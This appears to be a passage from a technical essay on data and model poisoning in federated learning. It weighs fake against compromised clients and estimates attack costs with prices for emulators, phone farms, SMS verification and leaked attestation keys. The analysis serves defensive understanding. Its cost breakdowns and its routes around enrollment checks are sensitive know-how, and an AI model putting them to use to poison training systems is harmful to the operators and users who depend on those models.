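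Clients no longer send updates in this system, so they can't use MPAF or PoisonedFL. Attackers can only poison the data, not the model updates, and this limit doesn't depend on trusting the phone's hardware. The server program has access to individual contributions inside its enclave, so in principle it could apply the median or Krum without revealing those contributions to Google.

The new system also changes how often each client takes part. For a Japanese keyboard model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them about equally often. In the older system, phones that were available more often were more likely to be selected, and only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days. A fake client that checked in every few minutes would therefore lose its advantage, as long as it could upload only once.

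An attacker could still upload invented text. To supply 1% of the data for the Japanese model, the attacker would need to make about 178,000 of the 17.8 million uploads, so the difficulty of the attack would depend on how many clients the enrollment checks admit.

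## What poisoning at scale costs with and without the barriers

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could afford to poison a large federated system. Much of the disagreement arises because some assume the server will enroll fake clients and others assume it will keep them out.

### The argument that production systems are safe

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that untargeted poisoning poses little danger to large production systems. Two of the four authors worked at Google. The paper pointed out that earlier studies assumed an attacker could control up to 25% of clients, which would be 250 million phones for an app like Gboard with about a billion installations.

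One estimate is that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.01% of clients for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device to rewrite its update. The limit rises to 0.1% for data poisoning, where the attacker only feeds false data to an unmodified app. Both figures come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from measurements.

The limits apply to compromised clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues barely consider fake clients because they assume that production systems already block Sybil attacks. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the provider should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning.

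An attacker who wanted to exceed the limits could buy phones at about $25 each and root them, pay for access to an undetected botnet, or build a botnet by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware software and Google's SafetyNet checks, and might also need a team of engineers to keep up with changes in the app and its training tasks.

The table shows the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report for plain averaging at their two limits.

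| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The losses from data poisoning are small, but losses of 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase seem large for a system the paper calls highly robust. The FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent, since the paper later reports losses of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, starting from 82.3%.

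Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy that the model reached in any round, which makes plain averaging look safer than it is. With plain averaging, the model learns nothing more once the server has selected one compromised client, so the figures for model poisoning mostly show how accurate the model had become before then.

In a production system, a compromised client would take part early in training. If the server picks 300 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are compromised, one takes part about every 33 rounds, or about 30 times in 1,000 rounds. The operator could restore the last good version of the model each time, but clipping the updates is simpler.

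The results with defenses are better evidence for the paper's conclusion. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks within the two limits lowered accuracy by at most one point on all three datasets. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the loss was below one point in most settings. In a longer test, 0.1% of clients sent poisoned updates for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

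PoisonedFL is newer than these tests and much stronger than the attacks in them. Xie and colleagues didn't test it at a 0.01% share, but it would probably do very little against norm bounding, because so small a share can barely move the model when updates are clipped.

### The reply that fake clients are cheap

Cao and Gong replied that security depends on the worst case. The server might select a compromised client near the end of training, when too few rounds remain to repair the damage. They considered this improbable when few clients are compromised, but in a large system with 300 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, there is a 26% chance that at least one compromised client takes part in the last ten rounds.

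This objection holds for plain averaging, but with norm bounding, one update among 300 can move the average by at most 1/300 of the clipping limit, so it does little harm even in the final round.

Cao and Gong accept that an attacker can't afford to compromise a large share of clients, but argue that the attacker can cheaply reach the same share with emulators. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* makes a similar argument about data poisoning, which becomes expensive in large systems because its success depends on the number of malicious clients.

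The argument works only if the server lets emulators join. Xie and colleagues cite next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard as a system that someone could attack with emulated phones on a laptop. But Gboard requires an attestation token, so the attacker would need a leaked key, unless Gboard accepts the weaker evidence that older phones provide. Attestation is also designed to detect the root access that Cao and Gong list as an advantage of emulators.

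*XFED*, which relies on compromised clients instead, describes how malware could attack Gboard. The malware spreads through malicious apps or software updates, waits until the phone takes part in training, and then alters the model update before the phone sends it. Because the infected phones act independently, the attacker avoids the cost and risk of running a command server. But the attacker still has to infect the phones, and would need 200,000 of them in a system with a million clients to reach the 20% share that *XFED* describes as typical.

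### Where weak protection makes attacks cheap

Mozaffari and colleagues expect fake clients in weakly protected systems rather than in applications such as Gboard. One example is a model trained on the users of a social network that already has many fake accounts.

One estimate of attack costs uses the example of a traffic model trained on images from internet-connected cameras. It assumes that control of a hijacked device costs $1 and that only 1% of devices have the target application. Getting 100 compromised clients therefore means hijacking 10,000 devices, which costs $10,000. Any hijacked device can serve as a fake client, so 112 fake clients cost $112.

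The table shows CIFAR-10 results with norm bounding at its stricter limit, when attackers control 10% of all clients. Accuracy without an attack was 78.86%.

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.52% |
| 110 fake, 1 compromised | $111 | 49.46% |
| 108 fake, 3 compromised | $300 | 46.22% |
| 106 fake, 5 compromised | $500 | 44.79% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.73% |

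The cheapest attacks cause most of the loss in accuracy. Spending $10,000 instead of $112 lowers accuracy by only another 11 points, and a $500 attack causes most of that further drop.

The price for a single compromised client is a little low. If 1% of devices have the application, a batch of 100 contains one on average but has a 37% chance of containing none. The attacker would need to buy about 300 devices to be 95% sure of getting at least one with the application.

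The hundredfold difference between fake and compromised clients also comes almost entirely from the assumption that 1% of devices have the application. That figure is probably far too low for Gboard, which is on about a billion phones, and too high for an app with a few thousand users. The $1 price is for a real device, and an emulated client would cost even less in a system without attestation. Many hijacked cameras and TV boxes would fail an attestation check, even though they are real devices.

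Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, make the same distinction between large and small systems. They consider Gboard and Siri relatively safe because poisoning them costs so much, but think that attackers could poison small and medium-sized systems built with common software libraries. The claim that production systems are safe was always about very large ones. This paper, *Back to the Drawing Board* and *Fake or Compromised?* are consistent with each other, but they are not independent because Houmansadr is an author of all three.

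Common software doesn't provide much protection by default. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms, some of which are only simulators. Three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer robust rules such as Krum. The other 11 have no listed defense against poisoning, although most support differential privacy, which usually involves clipping.

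### A model of the cost

To compare these attacks, suppose the attacker needs a round share r in a system with N genuine clients. If fake clients check in a times as often as genuine ones, the number of fake clients required is

M = rN / (a(1 − r))

and the cost of the attack is

C = E + M · p / (k · u)

where

- E is the fixed cost of engineering,
- p is the price of one phone, account or attestation key that the server accepts,
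- k is the number of fake clients that it can support, and
- u is the number of training runs in which the attacker can use it.

If the server rejects some of what the attacker buys, p has to include the cost of the rejected items. For rented phones, p is the rent for one run and u is 1.

Suppose an attacker wants to control 5% of the clients in each round of a system with a million genuine clients, using phones that check in twice as often as genuine ones. The attacker needs 26,316 phones. At $100 each, the phones cost $2.6 million before the first run. If they last for ten runs, that is about $263,000 per run, plus engineering.

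Shejwalkar and colleagues price a phone at $25. If each phone is used for one client in one run, controlling a 1% share of clients costs about $25,000 in a system with 100,000 genuine clients, $250,000 with a million, and $250 million with a billion.

Expressing the attacker's limit as a percentage is also a problem in this model, because the share an attacker can buy with a given budget depends on the system's size. In a system with a billion clients, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which cost $2.5 million at $25 each. The same budget would buy control of 9% of a system with a million genuine clients, or half of one with 100,000. If 0.01% is realistic for Gboard, it is much too low for smaller systems. Chen and colleagues call 1% to 10% practical, which may be about right for systems with a million clients or fewer, but they don't derive their range from prices either.

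### Current prices

The only measured prices here are for verifying accounts by text message. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, one verification cost $0.26 on average in the United States between July 2024 and July 2025. It cost $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. The prices come from an index of more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, which *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced.

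These averages can understate what a working account costs. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. If the buyer also pays for failed attempts, a $0.26 verification costs about $1.24 per working account from the first provider and $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of phone number. Many platforms recognize and block virtual numbers, but numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers.

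The other prices are assumptions:

- **Emulated client, $0.01:** A computer that costs $2 a day runs 20 emulators at once. If each check-in takes ten minutes, it can handle 2,880 a day, so a client that checks in daily for ten days costs less than a cent.
- **Hijacked device, $1:** This is the price that Mozaffari and colleagues assume.
- **Rented phone, $7.50 for a ten-day run:** The man in Zhejiang with 4,600 phones earned about $415,000 in under four months, or roughly $0.75 per phone per day. A farm's owner would presumably want at least that much from anyone else who used the phones.
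- **Cheap phone, $25:** This is the 2021 estimate from Shejwalkar and colleagues.
- **Farmed phone with current security updates, $100:** A farm that has to pass the strictest checks can't use the cheapest or oldest phones.

The table shows the cost of a 1% share at these prices, excluding engineering costs. These figures hold if fake clients check in as often as genuine ones and the attacker uses each phone or account for only one client in one run.

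| Type of client | Price | Basis | Checks it can pass | 100,000 genuine clients | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated | $0.01 | Assumed | None | $10 | $100 | $100,000 |
| Emulated, with a US phone number | $0.27 | $0.26 measured, $0.01 assumed | Phone number | $270 | $2,700 | $2.7 million |
| Hijacked device | $1 | Assumed | Attestation, if the device is certified | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
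| Rented phone | $7.50 | Assumed | Attestation | $7,600 | $76,000 | $76 million |
| Cheap phone | $25 | Assumed | Attestation, if certified and unmodified | $25,000 | $250,000 | $250 million |
| Farmed phone, up to date | $100 | Assumed | Strictest attestation | $100,000 | $1 million | $1 billion |

These costs are about 5.2 times as high for a 5% share, 11 times as high for 10%, and about 25 times as high for 20%.

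A phone-number check is a weak barrier. It raises the price of an emulated client from one cent to about 27 cents, but an attacker can still control 1% of the clients in a system with a million genuine ones for less than $3,000. Japanese numbers cost 19 times as much as American ones, but only a service with exclusively Japanese users could require them. An account-age requirement would raise the price further, but we can't tell by how much because the index measures new verifications.

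Attestation raises the attacker's costs much more. A rented phone costs 750 times as much as an emulated client, and an up-to-date farmed phone costs 10,000 times as much. The attacker may also run out of available phones before running out of money. To control one percent of all clients in a system with a million genuine ones, the attacker would need 10,101 phones, more than twice as many as the Zhejiang farm had. In a system with a billion genuine clients, the attacker would need about 2,200 farms of that size.

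#### Fixed costs

In small systems, an attacker can spend more on engineering than on clients. Suppose engineering costs $100,000. The table compares the total cost of a 1% share using emulated clients, which work only without attestation, and using rented phones.

| Genuine clients | Emulated clients | Rented phones | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $108,000 | 1.1 times |
| 1 million | $100,000 | $176,000 | 1.8 times |
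| 10 million | $101,000 | $858,000 | 8.5 times |
| 1 billion | $201,000 | $75.9 million | 377 times |

By this measure, attestation adds almost nothing to the cost of attacking a system with 100,000 clients but makes attacking a system with a billion clients very expensive. Raising the price per client therefore does the least for the small systems that most need protection.

However, an attacker using rented phones can usually choose only the training data, not the update. Finding and maintaining a way around this would add engineering costs that the comparison leaves out.

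False data may achieve very little. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a poisoned client could plausibly use up to 100 times as much data as an average honest one. Within that limit, they report that data poisoning had a negligible effect even when 10% of clients were compromised. In a system with a million genuine clients, an attacker would pay about $833,000 to rent enough phones for a 10% share and might hardly change the model. If this result holds in practice, tying each update to an unmodified app protects a small system more than the price of the phones does.

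Shejwalkar and colleagues based that result on label flipping. Other researchers did much more damage by choosing new poisoned images at every training step, but an attacker couldn't easily do that through an ordinary app.

#### The cost of using malware

At the prices Mozaffari and colleagues assume, the malware attack in *XFED* would cost $20 million if 1% of hijacked devices had the target app. The attacker would have to buy 20 million devices, about twice as many as BADBOX 2.0 infected, to get 200,000 suitable phones. An attacker who instead put malware into an update of the target app would not have to discard any devices, and the cost would depend on how hard it was to compromise the developer.

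Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an insider the more plausible route to a share of 10% or more, but think that someone with that much access could probably control the training server too. An insider who controlled the server would not need poisoned clients.

### Which assumptions matter most

The prices of phones and accounts are uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. Three other inputs can change the cost by much more.

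#### The population of the training task

Cost estimates should count only the genuine clients available for one training task, which can be far fewer than the number of installations. Gboard has about a billion installations, but when Google trained its Japanese model on phones, only 35.5 million phones were available over 38 days. At $25 a phone, a 1% share would cost about $9 million instead of $250 million. A model for a less common language, or a trial with 100,000 users, would be even cheaper to attack.

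An operator can therefore make poisoning more expensive by training one model for many groups of users instead of a separate model for each. But this could make the model less useful to each group.

If the attacker's phones are available ten times as often as genuine ones, the attacker can get a 1% share of a million-client system by renting only 1,010 phones, for about $7,600. A limit on check-ins would remove this saving and, unlike a stricter attestation policy, needn't exclude genuine users.

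#### The share that the aggregation rule requires

Requiring attestation can't make up for a missing clipping limit, because with plain averaging one fake client is enough to ruin the model. In a system with 10 million genuine clients, a run of 1,000 rounds with 300 clients each gives every client about a 3% chance of taking part. An attacker with 100 fake clients therefore has a 95% chance that the server selects at least one. At $25 each, 100 attested phones would cost $2,500, though the attacker would also have to get around their protections to write the update.

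With norm bounding, an attacker probably needs to control more than 1% of clients and may need less than 5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found little damage at 1%, while PoisonedFL broke norm bounding on CIFAR-10 at 4.8%. In a system with a million genuine clients, renting enough phones for a 5% share would cost about $395,000 per run, compared with $76,000 for 1%. A more efficient attack could therefore make poisoning several times cheaper even if phone prices stayed the same.

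The damage from an attack can depend as much on the task as on the aggregation rule. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients. The attack lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST, and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. An attacker would spend the same amount to cause a loss of 2, 17 or 32 points. They also reviewed 50 papers on defenses and found that MNIST was the most common dataset, so many published results probably overstate the share of clients an attacker would need to control for a harder task.

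Chen and colleagues argue that experiments exaggerate the danger because they let attackers take part in every round. They calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker would need to control 71 to be 99% sure of having at least four in a given round. This criticism is fair for attacks that depend on a fixed number of malicious clients, but it matters less for attacks such as PoisonedFL, whose effects add up over many rounds. If the server picked 300 clients per round, an attacker controlling 5% of all clients would have about 15 in each round on average and would almost never be absent.

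Their experiments show that paying for more clients may not help with backdoors. They tested six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% of clients malicious, random client selection, and clients that differed in their data, speed and connections. The server used plain averaging with no defense against poisoning. Several attacks worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, but on Texas100, a set of tabular records, three of the six remained weak at every share of malicious clients. On Purchase, one attack's success rose and fell as the share increased, and when it was most successful, it also sharply reduced the model's normal accuracy, which an operator would notice.

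#### The number of clients that one key can serve

A leaked attestation key can remove most of the cost that attestation adds. Suppose a key costs $1,000 and the server doesn't limit its use. For a 1% share of a system with 10 million genuine clients, the attacker needs one key and about $1,000 of emulation, or roughly $2,000 in total, compared with $758,000 for rented phones.

Suppose the server instead accepts at most 20,000 check-ins per key per day, as in the earlier example. If every client checks in once a day, a 1% share takes about five keys, a 5% share 26 and a 20% share 125. At the assumed price, 125 keys would cost only $125,000. But the attacker would have to find that many working keys at once and finish before Google revoked them, so supply would probably be a tighter limit than money.

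If a flaw lets one $100 phone create 1,000 accepted clients, each client costs 10 cents, less than a verified American account. For a large system, limiting clients per key and per phone is therefore more important than requiring more expensive phones.

### Would an attacker choose a more profitable crime?

Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that anyone able to run such an attack would have better uses for their engineers and access to phones. They could steal passwords, commit advertising or bank fraud, or demand ransoms. An attacker who controls people's phones could even make the apps behave as if a poisoned model were running, without poisoning anything.

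This argument is convincing when the attacker needs scarce resources. The rent of $7.50 per phone is an estimate of the income a farm's owner gives up by not using the phone to fake livestream audiences. For a 1% share of a system with 10 million genuine clients, that comes to $758,000 for one training run. The attacker might have to pay it again if the operator notices the problem and retrains the model.

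The argument is weaker for botnets, because an infected phone can train for a few minutes at night and commit advertising fraud for the rest of the day. Poisoning would then cost the botnet's owner little income, although it might increase the risk that someone discovers the malware.

The argument hardly applies where emulators can enroll, because an attacker who spends $100 on emulated clients isn't giving up a more profitable use of a phone farm. The attacker's engineers could still do other work, but attacking a small system that uses plain averaging may not require much engineering.

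Some attackers might also profit from poisoning itself. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a company could gain an advantage by making a competitor's model slightly worse, for example by holding it to 78% to 82% accuracy when it would have reached 85%. The competitor may never find out, because it has no way of knowing that 85% was possible. The motive is plausible, but the company would be paying to lower a competitor's accuracy by a few points in the hope that users would notice and switch.

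Attackers have a much clearer motive to poison recommender systems. PoisonFRS needed only about seven fake users to promote an obscure item to most users. If a real system required only a verified American phone number for each account, seven numbers would cost about $1.82. A seller could easily earn that back, so poisoning could be the more profitable crime in this case.

Governments and political groups may not care about profit. The University of Cambridge researchers studied the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of verifying a fake account rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They attribute the increase to demand from influence campaigns, which seems likely but is hard to prove from prices alone. They found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where campaigns can easily use an account registered in one country to influence people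 in another.

But political attackers also have cheaper alternatives to poisoning. An earlier study by one of the same researchers found that about €10 could buy some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. Someone who wants to influence voters would probably buy those rather than poison a keyboard's word predictions. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to damage a particular model, such as one that a rival company or a hostile country's hospitals rely on. That attacker would consider only the cost of the attack and the risk of discovery, not the income available from other crimes.
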